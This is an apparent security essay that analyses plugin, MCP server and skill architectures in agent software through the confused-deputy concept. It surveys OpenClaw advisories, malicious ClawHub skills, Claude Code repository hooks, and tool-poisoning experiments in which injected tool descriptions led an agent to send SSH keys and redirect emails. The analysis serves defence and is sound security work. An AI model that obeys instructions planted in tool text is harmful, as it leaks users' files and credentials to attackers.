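The first, CWE-441, is titled *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, and the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces it. It covers a product that receives a request and forwards it to an outside target without sufficiently preserving the request's origin, so the product appears to be the source. This counts as a vulnerability only if the product and the requester have different levels of access, the attacker cannot make the request directly, and the attacker can create a request that the product does not explicitly intend to forward.

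The entry's example is a chip on which low-privilege code is not allowed to read protected registers. The code instructs a memory controller to copy the registers to a location the code can read. The access check allows the copy because the controller makes it under its own identity. If the controller passed on the original requester's identity, the check would block the copy.

The smartcard flaw resembles this only superficially. The module's calls appeared to come from the service, but the service had no request to forward. It also could not have passed on the module's identity, because Android does not keep a separate identity for code within a process.

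MITRE's *CWE-829* fits much better. It covers a product that includes executable functionality from a source outside its intended sphere of control. MITRE says the product must effectively trust whatever it includes, and lists excessive permissions for the included code among the possible causes of harm. Its example is a login page that loads a weather widget from another website. Whoever controls that site can change the widget to send users' passwords elsewhere. The widget does not have to deceive the login page, because it runs as part of the page.

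GCVE also lists a flaw in agent software under CWE-829. The flaw, published in May 2026, is in how OpenClaw loads plugins.

Calling all of this a confused deputy may be correct, but it would make the term too broad to help anyone choose a remedy. According to a note in the CWE-441 entry, the term arguably covers most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, including buffer overflows, because the vulnerable program always has the authority that the attacker wants.

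Two labels seem to fit the smartcard case best. The service was a confused deputy, in a somewhat extended sense, when it loaded a stranger's module into itself. After that, the module had inherited the service's authority.

### The permissions as sets

Let H be the set of permissions that the host holds, and A the set that the add-on's own app holds. On the Nexus 6:

H = {use NFC, receive notice of start-up, write secure settings, modify phone state}

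Suppose the add-on's app has one permission of its own, so that A = {use the internet}. What the add-on's code can do depends on where it runs:

| Where the code runs | What it can do | On the Nexus 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the host's process | H | All four of the service's permissions, but no internet access |
| In its own process, under its own user ID | A, plus whatever the host's interface exposes | Internet access, plus whatever the service agrees to do for it |
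| In any process, under the user's account | All the user's rights | Does not arise, because Android gives each app its own user ID |

As Roland notes, the module in the first row does not get A directly. Its developer can still use both sets by having the module and the app exchange messages. A module that changes the phone state at the app's request is a deputy, but it does this by design, and the same developer wrote the app.

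The developer has slightly less power than a single caller with the union of H and A would have, because Android checks each caller separately. For example, changing secure settings requires two permissions, and the service had only one of them. If the add-on's app had the other, the union would contain both, but the module and the app would each hold only one, so a request from either should still fail.

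The developer also gains less than H, because ordinary apps can request the first two permissions in it. That leaves the permissions to write secure settings and modify phone state.

In the second row, the service can be a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. Suppose it offered drivers a function that changed the phone state for any caller. A driver in its own process would not hold the permission, but it could still change the phone state by calling the function. The manufacturer could fix this by checking the caller or removing the function. In the first row, there is no such function to fix, so the manufacturer has to move the code elsewhere or make H smaller.

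The third row describes the usual desktop arrangement, in which a separate process for the driver would have changed little.

### A print service as a test

We can test the distinction on a different kind of host, such as a hypothetical print service on a shared computer. The service can read every document in the queue and every file on the disk, and it loads drivers for different printers.

**A user asks it to print a file by name.** The user gives the name of a colleague's payslip, and the service opens the file with its own rights and prints it. This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, except that the service reads a file instead of writing one. The service is a confused deputy, and no add-on is involved. The remedy is for the user to pass an open document instead of a name. Miller and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sends a printer a request that includes a capability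 for the information she wants printed.

In the smartcard case, a user supplies a driver and the service loads it into its own process. The service is a confused deputy at that moment, because it lets an unprivileged user decide what code it runs. The driver inherits the service's authority and can read everyone's documents, so it no longer matters whether users pass open documents or names.

**The service runs the driver in a separate process with few rights.** The driver can't open the payslip itself. But if the service lets drivers request a font file by name and doesn't check whether they may read it, the driver could request the payslip instead. The service would then be a confused deputy even though the driver didn't inherit its authority, so it still needs to check requests carefully when the driver runs in a separate process.

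When an administrator installs a driver from a stranger's website, the service follows a legitimate instruction, because the administrator has the right to decide what the service loads. No less privileged party has misdirected the service, so it is not a confused deputy. But the driver runs in the service's process, so it inherits the service's authority and can read every document. A check on whether the administrator was allowed to install the driver would still pass.

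The smartcard service differs from this last case because nobody with the right to grant the service's permissions had approved the driver. A phone's owner might install an app without knowing that it contained a driver, and could not have granted it permission to modify the phone state anyway. People who install a plugin for an agent on their own computer are usually closer to the administrator, because they choose the plugin themselves and largely own the files and passwords it can reach.

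## Agent plugins that run inside the agent's own process

OpenClaw loads native plugins into its own process, much as the smartcard service loaded drivers. But OpenClaw's owner normally chooses each plugin, and the maintainers regard a plugin's full access to the host as a matter of trust, not a vulnerability. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the host can do and how a plugin gets into it.

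### What the Gateway can do

The Gateway is OpenClaw's central program. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes it as a broker between the other parts. It receives messages from chat platforms such as Telegram and Slack, starts the agent's work on them, and passes the commands the model requests to the process that runs them.

The Gateway needs credentials for this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that OpenClaw keeps the keys for its model providers in configuration files. The Gateway also needs a login for each chat account it serves. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an agent with the messaging tool can by default write to other conversations, including ones on other platforms.

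The agent can also run commands on the host, by default without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* bases this default on the assumption that there is a single trusted operator. If the owner has paired a Mac with the Gateway, the Gateway can also run commands on that Mac, within the limits set there.

Other defaults are stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the Gateway on an ordinary computer accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code. These defaults limit outsiders' access to the Gateway, but they don't restrict a native plugin, whose code already runs inside it.

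### From a folder to running code

OpenClaw's *Plugin load pipeline and registry* describes what happens when the Gateway starts. In outline:

1. The Gateway looks for plugins in the folders its owner has configured, in the agents' workspaces, in its global plugin folders, and among the plugins that come with OpenClaw. A *workspace* is a folder in which an agent works.
2. It reads each plugin's manifest, a file that describes the plugin. This does not run the plugin's code.
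3. It rejects a plugin if the file to be loaded lies outside the plugin's own folder, if any user of the machine can change the plugin's files, or if the files belong to the wrong user.
4. It applies the owner's settings to decide which of the remaining plugins to enable.
5. It loads the enabled native plugins into its own process.
6. It calls a function named "register" in each plugin and passes it an object called "api". The plugin uses this object to add its tools, chat channels, background services and so on to a central registry.
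7. The rest of OpenClaw looks in the registry when it needs one of these features.

Suppose the owner has installed a calendar plugin with a tool that finds free hours. When the model requests this tool, the Gateway runs the plugin's function inside its own process. The function can look up the calendar, but it could also read the configuration file that contains the provider keys.

OpenClaw plugins are meant to add features only through the registry, without changing the core program's data directly. This rule makes the software easier to maintain but probably does little against a malicious plugin, because no boundary inside the process enforces it. The OpenClaw project equates a malicious native plugin with arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process, and warns that even a bug in a non-malicious one can crash the Gateway.

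OpenClaw also accepts plugin packages in the formats of other agents, such as Claude and Codex. It treats these mostly as collections of skills and does not load their code into the Gateway, so the project considers them safer by default.

### The March 2026 advisory

OpenClaw offers plugins a helper function for running operating system commands. After a user reported this, the project published advisory GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf on 3 March 2026. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the advisory as *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026). The project argues that a plugin already has the same operating system privileges as the OpenClaw process, so the helper gives it no new privileges.

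This seems correct. The helper is a convenience, like the reference to the smartcard service's main object that each driver received. Removing the helper would have inconvenienced honest plugin authors without stopping a malicious one, who could have written the same function.

The advisory has a severity score of 6.9 out of 10 and gives 2026.2.19 as the planned patched version. But the remedies it lists are installing only trusted plugins, naming them in an allowlist, and clarifying the project's security policy. A scanner that only compares version numbers would report the problem as solved after the update, although plugins still run in the Gateway with all its rights.

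### Comparison with the smartcard service

| | Smartcard service | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searched all installed apps for certain package names | Searches configured folders, workspaces and its own plugin folders |
| Consent | The user installed an app, perhaps without knowing that it contained a driver | The owner normally installs and enables the plugin itself |
| Checks before loading | None on where the driver came from | The manifest, the location and ownership of the files, and the owner's settings |
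| Objects handed to the module | The service's main object | An object for registering features, with helpers such as the one that runs commands |
| Resulting authority | The service's permissions, including some that no user could grant | Whatever the Gateway's user account can do, plus its chat accounts and paired machines |

OpenClaw checks more than the smartcard service did. Its file checks make it harder for another user of the same machine to tamper with a plugin, but a plugin that was malicious when its author published it can pass all of them.

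Like the smartcard service, OpenClaw runs third-party code before it can check whether the module works as it should. The manifest lists what a plugin is supposed to provide, but OpenClaw can determine what the plugin actually registers only by running it. It can then reject a faulty registration, but a malicious plugin has already had a chance to do harm.

The differences in consent and authority matter more. The owner of a Gateway usually runs it under their own account and, unlike the phone's user, has the right to give a stranger's program that account's access. Such a program could read the owner's files, quite possibly including OpenClaw's configuration, even if it were not a plugin.

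OpenClaw also states that plugins are trusted code, whereas SIMalliance's requirements did not mention the risk to the service. The plugin inherits the Gateway's authority, but OpenClaw is not a confused deputy, because the owner is like the administrator who installed the printer driver.

A plugin can gain somewhat more access than an ordinary program would, because the Gateway connects things that are otherwise separate. Through the Gateway, a plugin can reach other people's conversations with the agent and, if the owner has paired one, another computer. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox for the agent's tools, but the Gateway and the plugins loaded into it run outside the sandbox.

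### A confused deputy in the plugin system

OpenClaw's plugin system has also had a flaw that fits Hardy's definition well. A plugin can add its own web addresses to the Gateway and ask the Gateway to start further agents. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), a security advisory published on 13 March, the Gateway handled these requests under an internal identity that always had broad administrator rights. A request to a plugin's web address could therefore trigger administrator-only actions without the usual authorisation.

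Here the Gateway used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it, as the compiler did when it wrote to the billing file. This could happen even if the plugin was not malicious. OpenClaw treated it as a vulnerability, even though it accepts that plugins can do anything the Gateway can. These positions are consistent because the person who benefited was the sender of the web request, whom nobody had chosen to trust.

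### Is it only a trust decision?

In the blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder lists "plugins execute code" among the reports the project rejects as false positives. Later advisories follow the same policy. One, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, treats installed plugins as trusted unless a separate boundary such as an approval rule or a sandbox fails.

There is a good case for this. A vulnerability normally lets someone do something they aren't allowed to do, and the owner of a computer is allowed to run code on it. The project also needs a way to sort its reports. By the founder's count, it received 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April 2026 and closed 746 of them as invalid. If every plugin that can run commands counted as a vulnerability, the only fix would be to redesign the plugin system.

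But the argument relies on the owner having made a decision, and that requires the owner to know several things.

The owner has to know that a plugin is a program with full access. OpenClaw's *Plugins* advises people to treat installing a plugin like running code, which is clear enough for a programmer. But someone who installs a "calendar plugin" may not realise that it can also read their email, because the name describes only the feature.

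OpenClaw's ordinary inspection command reads only a plugin's manifest and the stored records. A more detailed version loads the plugin into the inspecting program to report what the plugin actually registers, so an owner who uses it to decide whether to trust a plugin runs the plugin's code before deciding.

Consent also has to come before the code runs, and OpenClaw has repeatedly failed to ensure this. GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026) records that versions up to 2026.3.11 loaded plugins from a folder in the current workspace without any install or trust step. Someone who downloaded a stranger's project and ran OpenClaw inside it could therefore run a plugin they had never heard of. This is the closest parallel to the smartcard flaw, since the outsider only had to put code where the host would look for it. Version 2026.3.12 began requiring the owner's trust before loading these plugins.

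Mondoo, a security company, describes two later failures of the same kind. In versions before 2026.4.2, a workspace plugin could pose as one of OpenClaw's built-in chat channels and run before the owner had trusted it. In the other, which Mondoo lists as fixed in 2026.4.23, OpenClaw could run a setup file from the current folder while it was only checking the status of model providers. The maintainers fixed both as vulnerabilities, as their own position requires, because if only consent separates a trusted plugin from an attack, letting a plugin load without consent is a serious flaw.

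Owners find it harder to know what they are consenting to in the long run. Suppose the owner installs the calendar plugin in March, connects the company's Slack in May and pairs a Mac in June. The plugin's reach has grown twice without the owner making a new decision about it. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in a similar way, when staff gave it a license for an unrelated purpose.

The owner may also be deciding for other people. OpenClaw supports sharing a Gateway within a team whose members trust each other, and by default an unsandboxed agent with tools can read every user's transcripts on that Gateway. A plugin in the Gateway can presumably read them too. The members may trust the colleague who installed the plugin without having agreed to trust its author.

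The maintainers seem right that a deliberately installed plugin with full access is not, by itself, a vulnerability. They have less reason to assume that most owners know what they have agreed to. Calling the installation a trust decision also does not reduce the damage when an owner chooses badly or an attacker takes over a trustworthy author's account.

OpenClaw does not trust the language model in the way it trusts plugins. In OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, the project treats a manipulated model's ability to change protected settings as a vulnerability. Under the project's trust rules, a plugin that changed the same settings would be using rights it already had.

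### What the academic analysis found

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They assigned 28 of these, or 6%, to the distribution of plugins and skills, compared with 7 of 190 in their February count. The largest category was the Gateway's network interface, with 121 of the 470.

The February advisories on plugins and skills included a critical flaw in plugin installation, involving file paths that led outside the intended folder, and a serious flaw in how OpenClaw loaded certain modules. Suwansathit and colleagues trace both flaws to OpenClaw bringing third-party content into its trusted environment without verifying the content's integrity or origin. They conclude that the runtime had no policy control of its own over what gets executed through plugins and skills.

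Most of their detailed evidence concerns a malicious skill, which worked by giving instructions to the model and did not need to run inside the Gateway. The evidence is therefore more relevant to the danger of unvetted suppliers than to native plugins.

The 6% figure is also a poor guide to how risky plugins are. The maintainers reject reports that merely say a plugin can execute code, so a count of advisories hardly reflects that ability, which is the most important property of native plugins. The count shows where people found departures from OpenClaw's trust model but doesn't measure how much harm the model allows.

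### What had changed by late 2026

OpenClaw's documentation from late November 2026 still describes native plugins as running in-process without a sandbox, in the same words as in July. The changes between those dates mostly concern which plugins load and what the official interface lets them do.

In July, a workspace plugin with the same identifier as a built-in one replaced it once the owner enabled or allowlisted that identifier. OpenClaw described this as intentional and useful for development, but an owner who thought they had approved the built-in plugin could have got the workspace one instead. By November, approving the identifier no longer had this effect, and developers had to select a local copy by its path.

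OpenClaw now turns workspace plugins off by default. But if the owner has not set an allowlist, it still warns at startup that discovered plugins may load automatically. The owner has to inspect them and write the list.

OpenClaw also reserves a few functions for plugins from official sources. For example, a third-party plugin cannot use the official interface to start an agent's turn from an event handler or to raise its own rights in the Gateway. This may limit the damage from careless plugins, but it is probably weaker against malicious ones because the check and the plugin share a process. Roland had the same doubt about the smartcard service's access control enforcer.

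In May, OpenClaw had to restart the Gateway after someone installed or updated plugin code. By late November, a running Gateway could load the new code without a restart, which made plugins more convenient but no safer.

OpenClaw has also moved some file handling into a shared library that plugin authors can use, which blocks writes outside a chosen folder. The library protects against honest mistakes, but OpenClaw says in a post on its security plans that it "is not a sandbox", since a plugin that is allowed to run any command can bypass it.

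### Other agent software

Like OpenClaw, open-agent-tools-coder, a small agent project written in Python, runs plugin functions in its own process. Its plugins can add commands for the user to type. *Source code for oats.plugins.loader* shows that each command has a handler function, which the program looks up in a registry when it does not recognise the command as one of its own. The program gives the handler only a "minimal context" object, but this does not confine the handler, because ordinary Python code can reach much more of its process than the objects it receives.

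By contrast, clawpatrol, a gateway program documented on the Go package site pkg.go.dev, runs plugins in a sandbox by default. If a plugin declares that it needs full access to the host, for instance to read the user's cloud credentials, clawpatrol keeps it disabled until the operator explicitly approves that access. The operator still has to judge whether to trust the plugin's author, but is at least asked about full access rather than just about installing a calendar plugin.

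These projects are too small to show which design is most common, but they show that an agent can have plugins without loading all of them into its most privileged process. A plugin in a separate process may still receive the host's access keys. Another Go package on pkg.go.dev runs each plugin tool in its own process but by default passes on the host's environment variables, where many programs keep those keys.

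## Local tool servers and skill scripts that run as the user

A local MCP server runs outside the agent's process, so it can't directly read the runtime's memory as a native OpenClaw plugin can. But the server and the scripts in many skills normally run under the same user account as the runtime, so on an ordinary desktop they can open the same files.

### How a local server starts

Suppose a user adds a notes server so that an agent can search their notes. The agent's configuration gets a new entry containing the command that starts the server. Cantina, a security company, shows that the protocol's official software development kits (SDKs) for Python and TypeScript take the command and its arguments from this entry and have the operating system start that program as a child process.

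The runtime and the server then communicate through standard input and standard output, the two text channels that a program gets when it starts. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this the *stdio transport*. A search goes roughly as follows:

1. The runtime writes a request to the server's standard input, as a single line of structured text.
2. The server searches the notes and writes the result to its standard output.
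3. The runtime reads the result and adds it to the model's context.
4. When the user closes the agent, the runtime closes the input channel and waits for the server to exit. If the server keeps running, the runtime ends it by force.

The specification recommends that the runtime restart the server if it crashes. The Model Context Protocol also recommends that clients (the agent's side of the connection) support stdio whenever possible.

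These rules govern what travels over the channel. For example, the server may write only valid protocol messages to its output. The rules do not limit what the server does elsewhere, and the operating system has no record that this program is only supposed to search notes. The server could open the user's tax returns and send them over the internet without writing anything to the channel. The runtime's log would show an ordinary search.

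The runtime has some control over what it passes to the server. In the code that Cantina quotes, the SDK passes a default set of environment variables plus any listed in the configuration. This may keep an access key out of the server's environment, but the server can still read the key if it is also stored in one of the user's files.

### Where the maintainers draw the boundary

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project does not present stdio as a protection against malicious servers. Its security policy states that "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The client, in turn, controls the server process it started. The SDKs therefore do not try to defend either side from the other.

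This affects which reports the project accepts. If a server can crash the client over stdio, the project treats this as an ordinary bug. It treats the flaw as a security issue if the same code is also reachable over a remote connection, or if the flaw lets a server escape from a sandbox.

OpenClaw's maintainers used similar reasoning about the helper function that runs commands. A server that can delete the user's files gains little from crashing the agent. But this holds only if the server has the user's rights.

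The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes three ways a local server can lead to harm: the configuration may contain a malicious start-up command, the server may be malicious, or an attacker may reach a legitimate server that accepts connections from other programs. It requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command in full, warn that the command runs code on their system, and wait for explicit approval. It recommends but does not require running the server in a sandbox with few default privileges.

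A client can therefore follow every mandatory rule here and still start a stranger's server with all the user's rights. The approval step prevents servers from starting unnoticed, but the command often only names a package to download and run, so the user learns little from it about what the package does. Most people will have to decide whether they trust the package's author.

The same guidance recommends stdio for local servers, because only the client that started the server can then access it. This protects the server from other programs on the machine but doesn't protect the user from the server.

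The guidance's section on confused deputies covers servers that log in to another company's service on behalf of many clients. The guidance treats compromised local servers as a separate problem, which seems right, since a malicious server that the user installed doesn't need to trick another program into acting for it.

### How a skill's script runs

A skill's script doesn't need a permanent connection to the agent. Li and colleagues give the example of a PDF skill whose instructions tell the agent to run a script that extracts text. When the user asks for the text of a contract, the model reads these instructions and requests the command, which the runtime executes with its command-line tool. The script runs as a separate process, returns its output and exits.

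A skill can include an optional field that lists the tools it may use, but the specification does not define what a runtime must do with this list. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the list when deciding whether to allow a tool call, whereas Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. A company might test a skill in Claude Code, see that the restriction works, and then use the skill in a product built on the SDK, where the restriction has no effect. Li and colleagues argue that this is worse than having no list, because it gives people false confidence.

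Even in Claude Code, the list controls which tools the model can call but doesn't by itself limit what a script does once it runs.

The harm a skill could do therefore depends largely on which product runs it and with what settings. If the PDF script also contained hidden code that searched for saved passwords, on the Claude API it could search only the sandbox, but in Claude Code without the optional isolation it could search everything the user can read.

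### ChatGPT plugins, MCP servers and skills

Li and colleagues compare skills with MCP and with the plugins that OpenAI once offered for ChatGPT. The main differences are these:

| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2023, closed in April 2024 | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Where the code runs | On the provider's servers | On the user's machine or a remote one | On the user's machine or in a sandbox, depending on the product |
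| What the author declares | Each operation and its parameters | Tools and their parameters | A name and description, and optionally a list of tools |
| What the declaration limits | The requests the model can send | The requests the model can send, if the client checks them | Nothing under the specification, though some products apply the list of tools |
| Review before publication | Required, partly by people | Not required | Not required by the major marketplaces |

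The researchers rate the three mechanisms on eight security properties. ChatGPT plugins get the best rating on all eight. Skills rate poorly on the four properties that the specification determines, and their ratings for isolation and permissions vary by product. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they are consistent with the facts in the table.

The declarations for plugins and MCP servers describe what the model may request, but they don't restrict the code that handles those requests. A local notes server can declare a single search tool and still read the user's tax returns. The provider of a ChatGPT plugin could also do whatever it liked with the data it received, but its code ran on its own machines and had no access to the user's disk. Running the code remotely probably protected users more than the declaration did.

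This protection had drawbacks. Describing a plugin in the required format took programming ability, whereas anyone who can write instructions in plain language can write a skill. Plugins also could not express longer, multi-step procedures. Few developers and users adopted them, according to Li and colleagues, and OpenAI shut them down on 9 April 2024. Remote plugins were also poorly suited to work on local files, since the user would have had to send the files to the provider.

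Li and colleagues describe what an approved skill can do using two sets: H, all the actions available to the agent, and D, the actions the skill declares. Approving a skill permits everything in H, although a user who installs an image converter probably thinks they are approving only D, which might be reading one image and writing another. The undeclared actions, H \ D, remain available in later sessions.

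A sandbox makes H smaller, but without a reliable D nobody can check whether H is small enough. If a skill's needs have never been stated, a user who sees it contact an unfamiliar website can't easily tell whether that is part of its function. Li and colleagues consider this the most important difference between skills and the earlier mechanisms.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a requirement that would close this gap, called *tool integrity*. The system must confine every plugin, skill or script to its declared interface and documented behaviour. The paper assesses six general defences for agents and finds that none provides tool integrity. Those defences check whether the model calls the right tool with the right arguments, but they rely on the tool to do what its description says.

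### The OX Security dispute

In April 2026, OX Security, which sells security software, said it had found a critical and systemic vulnerability in MCP. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the flaw as a design decision in the official SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. An outsider whose input reaches the configuration for a stdio server can choose a command that the machine will run.

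For example, a company might run a website for building agents, with a form where visitors can add MCP servers. If the website passes a visitor's entry to the SDK without checking it, the visitor can run programs on the company's machine. The website is then a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it has a right to start programs that the visitor lacks, and the visitor's text determines how it uses that right. The SDK isn't told who wrote the entry, just as Tymshare's operating system wasn't told who had chosen the file name it received from the compiler.

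OX Security reports the following figures:

- The affected software has had more than 150 million downloads.
- More than 7,000 servers are publicly accessible, and up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable in total.
- Its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms.
- They made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects, which led to ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
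- They got a malicious test entry into nine of eleven MCP registries.

The first figure is not very informative, because one developer may download the same software many times and because it includes programs whose configuration only their owner can change. The six platforms and the ten entries are better evidence. OX Security's list of the ten gives the same identifier to two different products, so it may contain a mistake, but it names specific products and gives a status for each. It marked three as patched.

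OX Security sorts the attacks into four families. In three of them, someone gets a program to start a command that they had no right to start. In the first, outsiders enter a command through a product's web interface. In the second, they get around a product's own protections. In the third, prompt injection leads a coding tool to change its own MCP configuration. OX Security says the third attack affected five well-known coding tools but worked without any user action only in Windsurf.

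The fourth family is malicious servers in registries, which users install themselves. Such a server inherits the user's rights, as any program the user runs does, so checking who chose the command would not help. OX Security attributes all four families to one root cause, but they don't all have the same remedy.

OX Security asked Anthropic to make the SDKs start only servers described in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. OX says Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said developers were responsible for checking their input. According to bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, LangChain and Microsoft also said the behaviour was by design. They argued mainly that a universal standard should not restrict what developers can run. By then Anthropic no longer owned MCP, having donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic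 AI Foundation the previous December, according to Tom's Hardware.

The MCP project's guidance does not mention OX Security but takes the same position as Anthropic, that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable". It warns about one design, in which a separate local service starts servers on the client's behalf, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in a web page may be able to take control of the whole machine. The maintainers knew what stdio allowed before OX Security published its report. Cantina quotes their meeting notes of 31 March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

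The maintainers seem right that stdio is meant to start programs. The SDK can't distinguish a command the developer wrote from one a stranger typed into a form, but the product that calls the SDK often can. A list of approved commands would also be hard to get right, because many servers start through general-purpose package tools that can fetch and run almost any package. One of OX Security's ten entries is a way around such a list in the product Upsonic.

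But OX Security has a point about defaults. When so many products make the same mistake, a warning in the documentation is probably not enough. If the SDKs had refused unlisted commands unless a developer switched off the check, some of these products would probably have been safe. This would have done little to stop malicious servers that users install themselves.

### Malicious skills

In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated that a skill could deliver ransomware. Li and colleagues describe the skill as an apparently harmless GIF converter with a bundled script. When the agent ran it, the script downloaded and started the MedusaLocker ransomware, which encrypted the user's files. The script still returned normal output, so neither the model nor the user had any sign of a problem.

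This was a researchers' demonstration, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen. It does show how large H \ D can be, because the user's approval of a skill for making GIFs also allowed that skill to encrypt the disk.

Criminals were soon using skills on a large scale. In late January 2026, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and on 1 February disclosed a campaign now known as ClawHavoc. By 5 February, the Chinese security team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

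The attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated the download counts. Qu and colleagues add that the attackers presented many as tools for trading, cryptocurrency wallets or office work. Once installed, the skills stole saved browser passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other computers), keys for language model services, and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only an account more than a week old, so each attempt took little effort.

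The figure of 1,184 counts skills, not the people who installed them or lost anything. Li and colleagues report that in a later campaign on another marketplace, skills.sh, one malicious skill reached more than 1.7 million installations during July 2026 and collected credentials from developers' machines. But they also list inflated rankings among the campaign's methods, so some of those installations may not have been real. The hosting platforms removed the skill within twelve hours of being told about it, but this did not remove copies already installed.

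Running the skill's code in a separate process from the agent's would not have stopped the thieves in these campaigns, because most of what they wanted was in files that the user's account could open. The user had also installed the skill, which makes its script a Trojan horse in Hardy's sense. Some of the skills instead gave the agent written instructions to collect the credentials, so the agent itself carried out part of the theft.

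### Settings that started code before the user agreed

In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Claude Code that, unlike ClawHavoc, did not require victims to choose to install anything. Li and colleagues give it a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 and describe two related problems.

Programmers often download a *repository*, a folder with a project's code and its history, and open it in a coding agent. The repository can also contain settings for the agent. In Claude Code, these settings can define *hooks*, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. A malicious repository could define a hook that ran when Claude Code started, before it displayed the prompt to trust the folder. A repository's settings could also approve its own MCP servers in advance, so Claude Code started them when it loaded the project.

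Check Point disclosed a second flaw, CVE-2026-21852, at the same time. It let a repository's settings redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login tokens, to an attacker's server before the user was notified. Anthropic has patched both flaws.

The first flaw closely resembles the way the smartcard service found its drivers. In each case, the host looked in a place where outsiders could put code and ran what it found without asking anyone. The phone's owner had installed an app, and the programmer had opened a project, but neither had agreed to run the code. OpenClaw had the same problem when it loaded plugins from the current workspace.

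Claude Code was a confused deputy at that moment, in the same extended sense as the smartcard service. It had the right to start programs as the user and used that right for the repository's author. Unlike a smartcard driver, the new program ran in its own process, but this made little difference to the user because the program still ran under their account.

The two cases differ more in the authority the outsider gained. The code in a malicious repository gained only the programmer's own rights, which the programmer may share with any program. Claude Code's developer can therefore fix the flaw by making the program ask before it acts on a repository's settings, and Li and colleagues accordingly class the flaw as a repairable defect in one product. A prompt would not have been enough on the phone, because the owner could not grant the service's system permissions.

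## Tool text in the model's context: the agent as deputy

A driver could affect the smartcard service only by running as code inside it, but a tool can also affect an agent through its documentation, because any text in the model's context can influence the agent's next action.

Suppose a user connects an agent to a remote weather server. The server runs no code on the user's machine and can't open the user's files. But its author writes the description of its forecast tool, and could add an instruction to read one of those files and include the contents in the query. If the model complies, the runtime opens the file with its own rights and sends the contents to the server, even though the server's author has no permissions on the machine.

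### Tool poisoning

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) was the first public description of this attack, which it named *tool poisoning*. The attack works partly because the model receives a tool's whole description, while the user typically sees only a name or short summary.

The company tried it on Cursor, a widely used coding agent. In one experiment, the description of a tool for adding two numbers also contained a request for private files. The agent read the user's SSH keys and sent them to the malicious server as an extra argument. Cursor showed the user a confirmation dialog before the call, but the dialog did not include the full argument.

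In a second experiment, the researchers connected the agent to both a trusted email server and the malicious one. The malicious server's description gave false instructions about the trusted server's email tool, and the agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool, so a log of its actions may contain only calls to trusted tools.

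The outsider doesn't have to write an add-on. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, gives the example of a legitimate server that connects an agent to the user's WhatsApp account. A stranger can send the user a message containing instructions, and the server will deliver it to the model as an ordinary tool result. Willison concludes that the problem arises whenever a model with tools reads text from an untrusted source, whether or not it uses MCP, and describes such models as extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks. This problem is called *prompt injection*, and tool poisoning is one form of it.

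Skill instructions reach the model with more authority than tool results do. According to Li and colleagues, the runtime puts each skill's name and description into the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and treats the full text of an activated skill as an extension of that prompt. A skill can also influence later sessions that don't use it by having the agent write to files such as AGENTS.md, which many agents read at the start of every session.

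### How close this is to Hardy's compiler

The argument that the smartcard service is a confused deputy had three premises, and the third needed a generous reading. The premises apply more easily to an agent that reads tool text.

**The agent has authority of its own.** The runtime can open the user's files and log in to the user's email, while the weather server can do neither.

Whoever writes a tool's description has fewer privileges than the agent but chooses what the agent acts on. The description determines which file the runtime opens, much as the user's file name determined where the compiler wrote its output.

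**The agent uses its authority for that party.** It opens a file or sends an email using ordinary permissions, so this premise no longer has to be read loosely to hold.

The main objection in the smartcard case, that the module already had the service's permissions, also does not apply here, because text has no permissions and does nothing if the model ignores it. The email experiment, at least, also meets the formal definition from Rajani and colleagues, because the recipient of the emails depended on the attacker's text and the attacker could not have sent anything from the user's account directly.

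The analogy is weaker on what the deputy is confused about. The compiler could identify which file name came from the user and only lacked a way to specify to the operating system whose authority to apply. An agent can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that someone else has placed in the data, an earlier problem that Qu and colleagues call *attribution confusion*. The runtime can identify where each piece of text came from when it adds it to the context, but the call that the model then produces doesn't record which text led to it.

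In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces this to how language models work. A model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it does not process instructions and data differently. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can fully fix a classical confused deputy but can only make this one safer. His claim is about current models, and he says only that prompt injection *may* never have a complete solution.

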